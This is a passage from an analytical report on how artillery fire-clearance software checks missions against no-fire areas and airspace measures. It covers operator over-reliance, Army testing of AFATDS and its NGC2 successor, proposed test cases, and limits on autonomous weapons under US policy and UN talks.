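| Real conflicts among them | 20 | 20 |
| Needless flags | 210 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8.7%, or about one in 11 | 4.8%, or one in 21 |
| Owners' time, at four minutes per flag | 15 hours | 28 hours |

A "needless" warning here is one where the owner would have agreed. The software has applied its rule correctly, and the staff could not have known the answer without asking. Even so, an operator who sees 20 harmless warnings for each dangerous one may start to clear them by habit.

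A wider buffer can weaken the check if it leads operators to overrule more flags. Suppose that a 300-metre buffer flags 18 of 20 dangerous missions and a 600-metre buffer flags all 20. If operators overrule 10 percent of flags with the narrow buffer, they stop 16.2 dangerous missions on average. With the wide buffer, they stop more than that only if they overrule less than 19 percent. These figures are invented, but a commander who doubles the buffer needs to consider the same trade-off.

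Staffs can reduce needless flags without shrinking the buffer by deleting outdated areas, such as those that the 4th Infantry Division kept around empty towns. A program can also display the reason for each warning. "School 380 m from target" gives an operator more information than the yellow marker that appears for every kind of conflict.

### Accepting without looking

AFATDS requires operators to open the options before accepting them, which gives some protection against careless approval. But an operator can open a screen without reading it, and the requirement doesn't apply to missions that pass through automatically. Boatner, writing in Field Artillery, hoped that predictable results would give commanders the confidence to process missions with less human intervention. That confidence is useful when the settings are right, but it also makes people less likely to notice incorrect settings.

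Automation bias is excessive reliance on a computer's advice. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

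The unreported events resemble a mission that passes the geometric test because the no-fire area around a school is missing. The operator could notice the school on a satellite image but does not look because no warning appears. The wrong instructions are closer to a mistaken "Deny", which an operator might accept even though troops urgently need support.

Later experiments used military scenarios. In two studies published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to decide whether people in briefly displayed images were enemies or civilians, and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. In another 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or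 an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

None of these participants were artillery staff using AFATDS, and their mistakes would not have killed anyone. Trained operators may be more careful, but they also work when tired and with several missions waiting. The experiments are good evidence that people using an aid miss errors they could have found without it, but they don't provide a rate that a designer could apply to fire missions.

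The Army's research on AFATDS operators has focused on making the program easier to use. Savage-Knepshield (2020), in *Driving Intuitive System Design with Usability Metrics*, reported that 994 users with a combined 8,589 years of artillery experience had contributed to the redesign. The Army wanted to cut training from 120 hours to 40. For most tasks, it aimed for 85 percent of test participants to finish without help, and for 100 percent on tasks critical to safety.

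A simpler program should give soldiers fewer reasons to switch to voice communication. Measuring over-reliance, though, requires giving operators missions with known errors and counting how many of those errors they catch with and without the software's advice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of American Patriot air defence batteries trusted their software too much and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard. On 2 April, a Patriot system mistakenly reported a ballistic missile, and the engagement that followed killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto it, but nobody was hurt.

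The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Even rare errors mattered, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000 would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

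Artillery fire missions differ from Patriot engagements in where the target comes from. Patriot's software detected an object, classified it as a threat and presented it to a crew who had very little time to decide. In artillery clearance, an observer or sensor has usually identified the target already, and the software checks for reasons not to fire. Trusting the system too much could lead a Patriot crew to fire on a false alarm, but it is more likely to lead an artillery staff to fire because the software failed to raise a warning, or to withhold fire because of a needless one. Clearance also usually leaves time to call somebody, although an observer under mortar fire may feel there is none.

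### Telling good overrides from bad ones

An override can allow a mission that a bad rule wrongly flagged, or it can defeat a good rule, and the override rate alone does not distinguish between the two. With the 300-metre buffer in the example above, an ideal staff would overrule all 210 needless flags and none of the 20 real ones. Its override rate would be 91 percent, which might alarm an inspector, but a much worse staff could have the same rate.

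| | Careful staff | Careless staff |
|---|---|---|
| Needless flags overruled, out of 210 | 210 | 195 |
| Real conflicts overruled, out of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Override rate | 91% | 91% |

To tell these staffs apart, a reviewer has to judge each flag after the mission. The reviewer should see what the staff knew at the time but not what it decided, since knowing the decision could influence the judgement. The review must also include missions that the staff stopped. Otherwise reviewers will count bad overrides but miss cases where an observer waited under fire because an operator obeyed an outdated no-fire area.

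Each record should include the warning, the measure that triggered it, the recommendation, the final decision and the operator's reason. It should also show how long the screen was open, how the owner replied and where the shells landed. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "owner agreed by voice" or "area out of date", would take an operator only a few seconds. If "area out of date" appears often, the staff should correct the database. If operators give no reason for most overrides, their commander should find out whether they are reading the warnings.

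The military lawyer's notes from the 4th Infantry Division's 2001 exercise were part of such a record. Allen wrote in Field Artillery that the division gave the notes to its information operations and public affairs staffs so those staffs could answer questions about civilian harm. The notes could also have helped the artillery staff find measures that commanders repeatedly overruled.

Collecting the digital data is practical, but judging the operators is harder. Meliza, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, and colleagues examined how automated systems could gather the content of digital messages and operators' interactions so that trainers would not have to track them by hand. Test staff at Fort Sill already use instruments that capture all the digital data passing between AFATDS and related systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Ft. Sill Artillery Soldiers test updates to advanced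 high-tech targeting systems*. Goodwin's *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* found that units liked many of the available tools for assessing operators, but that researchers still needed to validate them formally.

Detecting rare errors also takes many reviews. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen overrides and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a brigade that overrules 400 flags could expect four dangerous missions among them. The sample must include missions cleared by voice and chat, which somebody would have to enter afterwards. Otherwise, a staff could make its record look better by clearing its most doubtful missions by radio.

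## Testing new versions and replacement software

Reviews of overrides can reveal a fault only after units have started using the software. The Army tries to find faults earlier through operational tests, in which ordinary soldiers use a new version on realistic missions. A new system goes through a full initial operational test, and later versions usually get a smaller limited user test. Officials use the results to decide whether to grant materiel release, the Army's formal approval to issue the version to units.

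### From the first test to Version 6

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges tests independently of the offices that buy the equipment. The history of AFATDS in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) includes these tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial operational test, 1995 | Effective and suitable overall, with some shortfalls |
| Limited user test, 1996 | Most corrections worked, but AFATDS occasionally deleted fire missions or crashed after sending a fire plan |
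| Limited user test, October 1997 | Good enough for release on newer computers |
| Marine Corps assessment, March 1998 | Equipment unsuited to units on the move, but artillery units found the automated support acceptable |
| Joint test in 1998 and retest in 1999 | The retest demonstrated corrections in areas such as air operations, naval gunfire and fire planning |
| Limited user test, February to March 2001 | AFATDS did not adequately demonstrate gunnery calculations or adjust-fire missions |
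| Retest, September 2001 | Marked improvement, but not enough for release |

The Army put the 1996 version into full production despite the deletions and crashes. A deleted mission leaves the troops who requested it without support, and its clearance record may disappear too. DOT&E later reported that the Army had demonstrated corrections to every problem found in 1995. The report doesn't give the number of missions, deletions or crashes, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

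The version that had problems in 2001, later renamed Version 6, had to do more than earlier versions because it was meant to replace two other programs, one that calculated firing data for cannon and one that directed rocket launchers. According to Major Williams in Field Artillery, the rocket program also checked missions against coordination measures, air corridors and terrain in the rocket's path. Williams warned that AFATDS would not perform every task the way the older programs did. When a new program takes over a safety check, testers should therefore run the same missions through both the old and new programs and explain every difference in the results.

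The operators contributed to the poor result in early 2001. DOT&E found that they generally did not know how AFATDS processed air missions. The September retest used the same scenario, which made the two results easier to compare, but soldiers who had seen it before might have done better even with unchanged software. A retest should also include missions that the operators have not seen.

After further corrections, Version 6 passed a confidence test in December 2001. DOT&E's report, published two months later, does not mention this test, so it is unclear whether the test covered the adjust-fire missions that had caused trouble in the spring. The Army scheduled release for April 2002 and planned to finish issuing the software in the summer of 2003.

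### Testing AFATDS with other systems

The 2001 tests were also meant to show whether AFATDS worked with the Army's other command programs, including the one that supplied friendly positions. The Army postponed this part because the links between the programs were not mature. DOT&E concluded that it was no longer enough to test each program separately. In autumn 2000, crews testing an upgraded tank had already been unable to demonstrate automated calls for artillery fire because the other command systems were absent.

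Many of the Army's other digital systems were also behind schedule. In 2000, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined 56 of them and estimated that about half might miss the Army's 2004 deadline and another fifth certainly would. One reason was a lack of operational tests.

Software also changes after its test. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* describes an unnamed major programme office that implied its operational test was irrelevant 18 months later because the system had changed so much. DOT&E's answer was to keep testing systems for as long as they change. This costs money that programme managers might prefer to spend on new functions. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) lists $76.7 million for AFATDS Version 6.4 and its successors over fiscal years 2004 to 2007. Testing and release accounted for $12.2 million, or 16 percent, and the yearly share varied from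 7 to 23 percent.

By June 2021, testers at Fort Sill could put AFATDS under a realistic simulated workload. Systems from all four services exchanged missions with it, according to the U.S. Army. Testers could use this method and the recorded digital traffic to measure how often the geometric test is wrong, if they know in advance which missions should conflict. The Army's account, written during the test, gives no results.

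### Why the Army is replacing AFATDS

In November 2023 Colonel Matt Paul, a project manager for Army command software, called the existing fires capability robust but said it had not been built for the way the Army would have to share data. Demarest reported that the Army wanted teams of companies to do the work instead of a single contractor. Two months later Mark Kitz, who headed the office responsible for the software, ruled out writing a replacement from scratch. "The Army has enough failed software-development programs," he said (Demarest, 2024, *Kitz eyes commercial software to coordinate US Army firepower*). His office wanted to replace AFATDS because it was old and its internal workings were clumsy.

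The case for replacing AFATDS was about sharing data and maintaining the software. Neither official said that it cleared missions incorrectly, so the Army still has to show that its successor clears missions at least as reliably.

The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) is one of many applications in NGC2. The programme has four layers: applications, shared data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that carry messages (GAO, *Army Modernization*, 2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, expects units to add and drop applications "all the time" (Walker, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*, 2026).

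This arrangement spreads the clearance check across several products. One company may write the rule for a no-fire area, another may store the area's shape, and a third may supply the radio that delivers updates. Suppose the data layer stores a helicopter corridor's height above sea level, but the application reads it as height above the ground. Each product could pass its own test, yet together they could clear a shell to pass through the corridor. The Army therefore needs to test all the products together and make one organisation responsible for the result.

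Frequent updates have a similar trade-off. In 2001, about six months passed between the failed test and the retest. Continuous delivery could send units a correction within days, but it could send a new fault just as quickly. If each monthly update has a 1 percent chance of breaking the clearance check, the chance that at least one breaks it is 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and 45 percent over five years. Rerunning a full set of clearance tests before each update would catch many of these faults.

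### NGC2 from prototype to delivery

The Army tried NGC2 first with small groups and then with whole divisions. In March 2025 soldiers led a "proof of principle" at Fort Irwin, California, described by Heininger (2025), in *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*. The Army then gave prototypes from two companies to different divisions. GAO lists the main division trials:

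| Trial | Division | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting | 4th Infantry Division | Monthly, August 2025 to March 2026 | To test all four layers with Anduril's prototype |
| Lightning Surge | 25th Infantry Division | Throughout 2026 | To test Lockheed Martin's prototype on hardware from an earlier network upgrade |
| Ivy Mass | 4th Infantry Division | May 2026 | To find problems at division level before the main trial |
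| Project Convergence Capstone 6 | 4th Infantry Division | July 2026 | To test the division's prototype in combat-like conditions |

Soldiers used AXS during a live-fire exercise with M777 howitzers in February 2026, according to a photo caption in Walker's article. DVIDS reported that in May the 25th Infantry Division connected sensors, fires systems and airspace management through one data platform, working from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines. A shared platform could give the geometric test current aircraft positions, but DVIDS did not say how the division cleared its missions.

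In June the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for all units, in partnership with Palantir, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the choice shifted Lockheed to helping install Anduril's product.

On 29 July, at the end of the main trial, the Army announced that NGC2 was "ready to scale". The ten-day trial involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized". Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they liked the live location tracking, but that connections failed fairly often, some applications lacked data they needed and hardware overheated. They cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

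The failed connections matter most for clearance because they can leave stations with outdated coordination measures. The leaders who said NGC2 was ready were also responsible for it. More independent evidence comes from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which assessed a trial in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command found the communications links resilient and effective, although the trial had not stressed them to full capacity. The command left closer examination of degraded connections and system vulnerabilities to later tests. Neither GAO's summary nor the Army's announcement gives the number of missions the software checked against coordination measures or the number it wrongly passed.

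Earlier, in 2025, an internal Army review had warned of serious security weaknesses in the prototype, including poor control over access to data. The Army replied that the review had identified the problems early enough to deal with them. Access control matters for clearance, as the faulty permissions in the failed merger with JADOCS had shown. In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that a draft defence law in Congress would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army Secretary submitted a detailed report.

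The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. It requested about $3.3 billion for the programme in fiscal 2026, but GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule of which units it would equip each year nor an estimate of the lifetime cost. GAO recommended producing both, and the Pentagon agreed. After I Corps headquarters, the next new division on the list is the 7th Infantry Division, in fiscal 2027.

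In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million over one year to build NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). One of them, General Dynamics Mission Systems, also makes the Army's airspace program, TAIS. If each company supplied one application, testers would have nine connections to check with a shared data layer, compared with 36 if every pair exchanged data directly.

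*Army mortar crews trade laptops for phone app* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Army tested its new Mortar App for about three years before releasing it in March 2026. The app, which calculates firing data on phones and tablets, is much simpler than NGC2, whose prototype phase lasted ten months. The comparison is rough because the Army plans to keep testing NGC2 while delivering it, but units will rely on the software during those later tests.

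### Where machine learning enters

Machine-learning tools find patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. In NGC2 they are part of the data layer and some applications. Brigadier General Antwan Dunmyer, who directs the Army's centre for command doctrine, expects them to speed up staff work, and Ellis described using AI in models that help a staff think through an operation, according to Walker. Public accounts of NGC2 do not describe a machine-learning tool that performs the geometric test or answers a clearance request.

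Such tools can still affect clearance by increasing the number of missions. The U.S. Army says NGC2 lets soldiers attack more targets in less time. If a brigade went from 20 missions an hour to 60, and 23 percent of them conflicted with a measure, as in the earlier model of a 5-kilometre zone, the owners of the measures would receive about 14 requests an hour instead of five. At four minutes each, the requests would take about 55 minutes of every hour instead of 18, and the owners might start approving them without checking them properly.

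If a future tool proposes another gun or flight path to avoid a conflict, the program should run the ordinary geometric test on that proposal. Testers can work out that test's correct answer in advance, whereas a learned model may give the right answer in thousands of cases and still fail in one that looks almost identical.

### Test cases for clearance software

A test of the clearance function should include missions just inside and just outside every type of measure, expired or missing measures, lost links, and wrong inputs. The three cases below use the orchard and school from earlier sections, with positions in metres east and north of the corner of the battalion's zone. The expected results are requirements a buyer could set, not descriptions of how AFATDS or AXS behaves.

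Case 1 tests the edge of a no-fire area. The school is 4,300 metres east and 2,600 north, in a no-fire area with a radius of 200 metres. With a 300-metre buffer, the software should report a conflict for any target within 500 metres of the school.

| Target (east, north) | Distance from school | Correct result | Fault that would give the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,801, 2,600 | 499 m | Conflict | The program leaves out the buffer |
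| 3,800, 2,600 | 500 m | Conflict | The program tests for "less than 500" instead of "no more than 500" |
| 3,799, 2,600 | 501 m | No conflict | The program rounds positions to the nearest 10 metres |
| 3,850, 2,150 | 636 m | No conflict | The program uses a square instead of a circle |

Time limits need the same treatment. If the area takes effect at 14:00 and a gun fires at 13:59:30, a shell with a 55-second flight lands at 14:00:25. The program should report a conflict, but will miss it if it checks only the time of firing. A mission that passes at 13:50 and waits until 14:05 needs a second check just before release.

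Testers should repeat these checks for the six main coordination measures and the five standard airspace measures. Testing all 11 measures with three positions, three times and five kinds of weapon gives 495 combinations. At five minutes each, these would take a person about 41 hours, so a computer should run them before every update.

In Case 2, a fire direction center loses its connection at 13:55. At 14:00 the brigade creates a no-fire area with a radius of 200 metres around a clinic, and at 14:05 the center receives a mission against a target 350 metres from the clinic. The center's local data do not include the no-fire area and contain no conflict, but the mission is unsafe to release.

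The buyer might require the program to hold any mission if the station last confirmed its measures more than five minutes ago. The screen should display the age of the data and an instruction to check with the brigade by voice. When the link returns at 14:10, the program should load the new area, retest every unfired mission and send a clearance request for this mission. If the owner does not answer, the mission should remain on hold.

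In a second run, the testers delete the clinic's area from every station but leave all the links working. The geometric test cannot detect this omission, so the run checks whether the staff find it by comparing the database with the brigade's written orders.

**Case 3: a wrong target location.** The mortar is 4,600 metres east and 2,000 metres north, and the observer is 2,000 metres due south of it. The observer reports the correct bearing and distance, but the tester enters the wrong grid reference from the earlier example, which is 900 metres too far west. The wrong reference passes even with a 600-metre buffer.

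The program should detect that the grid reference does not match the bearing and distance, and stop the mission. Once the operator corrects the grid reference, the program should rerun the geometric test and send the two clearance requests that the orchard mission needs. In some runs, the tester should turn off the comparison of locations without telling the operators, to measure how often they notice the error themselves.

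The test record should include every warning, request, reply and release, with the time and the person responsible. It should also identify the software version and the measures in force at the station. If 1,000 missions enter the system, the numbers fired, denied, cancelled and still waiting must add up to 1,000. This count would reveal deletions like those of 1996.

Testers should count the dangerous missions that a program passes separately from the safe missions that it flags, since a program that flags everything will never pass a dangerous mission. They should also add random missions to the planned cases, because nobody can anticipate every fault. If the program stops all of 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous missions, the true share it would wrongly pass is probably below 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to the tested version and to missions like those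 in the sample.

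## Applying the checks to autonomous weapons

In every test case so far, the software receives a target before a weapon fires, but an autonomous weapon may choose its target after launch. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some loitering munitions work this way. These small aircraft carry a warhead and circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack. At launch, there is no aim point for the geometric test to check. By the time the weapon picks one, the staff may have changed the measures and the radio link may be down.

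The checks also have to cover a larger area for a longer time. A howitzer mission with a 300-metre buffer covers 0.28 square kilometres, and the shell is in the air for about 55 seconds. A munition that may attack anywhere in a 4-kilometre square, with the same buffer, covers 21 square kilometres for perhaps 40 minutes, which is about 75 times the area and 44 times the flight time. A neighbouring battalion agrees to such a mission before anyone knows what the target is or where it will be.

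Many guided weapons avoid this problem because an operator picks the target first. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. The clearance process can therefore stay almost unchanged for a missile that homes in on one chosen tank, but not for a munition programmed to find any tank of a certain model.

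According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a weapon that handles the whole process on board, although Russia's V2U drone has come closest. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition, are already routine in Ukraine. CSIS is using a demanding definition, given that Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, can find and attack a radar by its emissions without an operator choosing that radar.

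### What carries over from fire support

| Part of the check | What carries over | What an autonomous weapon also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored areas | Shapes, types and heights | A copy on board, and a permitted area outside which the weapon never attacks |
| Time limits | A start and an end for each measure | A clock that works without satellite signals, and a latest time for any attack |
| Owners | The headquarters whose agreement the mission needs | Agreement before launch to a whole area and period, and a way to withdraw it |
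| Logs | Records of warnings, replies and releases | A record that leaves the weapon before the warhead destroys it |
| Geometric test | The same arithmetic | A test on board, for each target, just before the attack |
| Age of the data | Version numbers and the time of the last update | An expiry time, because nobody on board can telephone the brigade |
| Response to doubt | The mission waits while the shell stays in the gun | A safe action for a weapon that is already in the air |

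The weapon may attack only inside its permitted area, which reverses the usual default. It may not attack a school outside the area, even if nobody has drawn a no-fire area there. Inside the area, failing to record a school is as dangerous as it is when the weapon is a howitzer.

Logs are harder to keep than the table suggests. A munition that attacks while its link is down destroys the only record of its decision, so investigators would mostly have data from munitions that did not attack. A designer could have the munition leave a small recorder behind, or allow attacks without a link only where another drone can watch.

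### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires tests, training and doctrine that give "sufficient confidence" in several properties of a weapon. One is that it will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive excludes unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells.

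Before formal development of most autonomous weapons, two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design meets this rule. A second senior review follows before units receive the weapon. Some weapons are exempt from both reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile or drone attacks. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews. The general rule on time and area does not appear in the waiver clause.

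Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, compared it with the 2023 revision for CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank. The original limited only the duration of an engagement, and the revision added a geographic limit. The revision also replaced the duty to "ensure" these properties with a duty to provide sufficient confidence in them, which Scharre called a softer requirement.

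The directive leaves most of the engineering open. It sets no buffer distance or maximum age for the data, and it does not explain what ending an engagement means for a munition with 20 minutes of fuel left. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing, so designers have to plan for a lost link. But it also calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it cannot be read as requiring designers to minimize risk with a weapon that never fires.

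These limits may have changed since. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace. In a letter to the defense secretary, he credited the existing policy with keeping weapons "geographically delimited in use" and asked what would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). He warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, and of adversaries who might trigger an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

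The wording of the definitions is also in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of starting again. The outcome matters for clearance because the distinction between a selected target and a type of target determines which weapons need the senior reviews.

### The Red Cross's limits and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published its position in May 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that people design or use to attack human beings. For all others it proposes four kinds of limit:

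- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can make a judgement about a specific attack
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on the relationship between person and machine, so that somebody can supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time.

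A permitted area with a time limit would satisfy part of the second proposal. The proposal's reference to "scale" would also require a limit on the number of attacks, which a geometric test does not provide. The fourth proposal is hard to reconcile with any weapon that keeps attacking after its link fails.

In October 2023 the organisation's president and the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Several delegates repeated the appeal at a meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's expert group had already agreed in May 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the targets of autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operation.

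The group then worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Consensus on that wording was provisional until the states had agreed on everything. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

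The decision was up to a conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). It ran into the early hours of the 21st and ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Stanciuc (2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028.

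Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that states are instead to develop an instrument by consensus, and that it may not be legally binding. Any one party can therefore block a binding limit on area or time. For now, such limits depend on national policy and the general laws of war.

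### The case for software that enforces bounds

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known proposal for building limits into a weapon. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), which he wrote with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, describes a program that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. The program is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

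The governor first checks a proposed attack against a list of prohibitions and blocks it if it violates any of them. It then looks for an order that actively requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none. If the attack passes both steps, the program compares the available weapons and aim points, estimates the harm to civilians from each, and looks for a combination that keeps the harm within the limit for that target. The first step resembles the geometric test in fire support. The second is stricter than anything in that test because it requires an order for the attack as well as the absence of a prohibition.

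Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because cemeteries were on its list of protected places. The scenario was based on a 2006 decision by American forces in Afghanistan not to attack Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulation supplied the identity of the people and the place, so it tested how the program applied its rules but not how well it recognised fighters or cemeteries.

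Arkin argued more broadly that machines might come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin cited an Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating them.

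Defence engineers have since shown that software can enforce some physical limits reliably. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a program that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the program takes control and pulls up. It has saved at least ten pilots. In 2022 and 2023, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA let machine-learning programs fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights. Separate safety software monitored their commands, and during the dogfights the pilots on board never had to take over to stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

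The same division of labour could work in a munition. A learned program would look for targets, and a short, conventional program would check each one against the stored areas and the clock. Engineers can test the conventional program exhaustively even if they cannot explain every decision of the learned one. A bounded area also gives them a definite range of terrain and vehicles for training and testing the learned program.

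The comparison with the F-16 is limited. An aircraft heading for the ground almost always has one safe action, to climb, but when a munition's target is uncertain, there may be several possible actions, each with its own danger. CNAS (2021) therefore focused on how commanders use such weapons, and proposed seven principles to supplement the directive, preserve human judgement and reduce the chance of losing control.

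### What geometry cannot decide

Critics of the governor accept that a program can keep a weapon inside a square, but doubt that it can make the decisions that the laws of war require there. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter who surrenders gains protection, but neither change depends on where the person is. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a mother running after her children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. Another person could recognise her fear, while a machine might register two armed figures and a third approaching.

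Proportionality is harder still. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a farmhouse stands 100 metres from the orchard mortar. A commander might reasonably accept some risk to the farmhouse if the mortar is firing on an infantry company, but the same risk may be excessive if the crew has abandoned the mortar. The distance is the same in both cases, so no geometric test can distinguish them.

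Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, split proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. Software can help with the easy problem, which is to choose the weapon and aim point that cause the least harm. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies any harm at all. Arkin's governor handles the hard problem with limits that people set in advance, so it applies their judgement to a situation they have not seen.

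Supporters can reply that bounds are meant to keep the weapon in places where the difficult questions seldom arise. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can help. Suppose a munition's recognition program correctly identifies 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for them.

| Vehicles in the permitted area | Military trucks selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selected targets |
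|---|---|---|---|
| 2 military, 100 civilian | 1.9 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 2 military, 5 civilian | 1.9 | 0.05 | 3% |

The recognition program performs equally well in both rows. Moving the permitted area away from traffic protects civilians more than most improvements to the program could. The Red Cross's proposal to use these weapons only where there are no civilians relies on the same effect.

Critics answer that the second row is true only while the staff are right about who is in the area. A road can fill with refugees in an hour, and the stored measures go out of date as quickly for a munition as for a howitzer. Critics also object to Arkin's comparison with frightened soldiers. They think it is fairer to compare the weapon with an operator who watches through the munition's camera from a safe distance, because that operator is also in no danger and can wait.

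Supporters have a strong reply to this last point. The operator needs a radio link, and jamming often cuts it. If every munition aborts its attack when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat the weapon with a cheap transmitter. The disagreement is then about how long an earlier human decision stays good enough to act on, which depends on the situation on the ground.

### A no-fire area that arrives too late

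Suppose a battalion launches a loitering munition at 14:00 with enough fuel for 40 minutes. It may attack one type of mortar-carrying truck within a square 4 kilometres on each side, and it carries a copy of every measure in force. At 14:08 jamming cuts the link. At 14:10 displaced families stop at a farm inside the square, and the brigade draws a no-fire area with a radius of 300 metres around it. At 14:15 the munition finds a matching truck 200 metres from the centre of that area, but its copy of the measures shows no conflict because it doesn't include the new no-fire area.

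| Action | If the new area covers the target, as here | If nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It attacks the truck beside the families | It probably hits the truck |
| Hold | It circles, and drops the target if the link returns with the new area | It may lose the truck |
| Abort | It attacks nobody | It loses both the truck and the munition |

Holding turns out well if the link returns at 14:25, because the munition then loads the new area, repeats the test and does not attack the truck. If there had been no new area, the ten-minute wait could have let the truck get away. If trucks stay in place for an average of ten minutes, like the launchers in the earlier example, the chance that this one is still there after the wait is 37 percent.

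Holding also needs fuel and airspace. The staff cannot see whether the munition is circling or has already crashed, so they have to keep its holding area clear of helicopters until 14:40. The munition has to abort, perhaps at 14:35, while it can still reach a place to land or destroy itself. That place could also have people in it by then, so a careful planner would choose several and have the munition's camera check for people before it descends.

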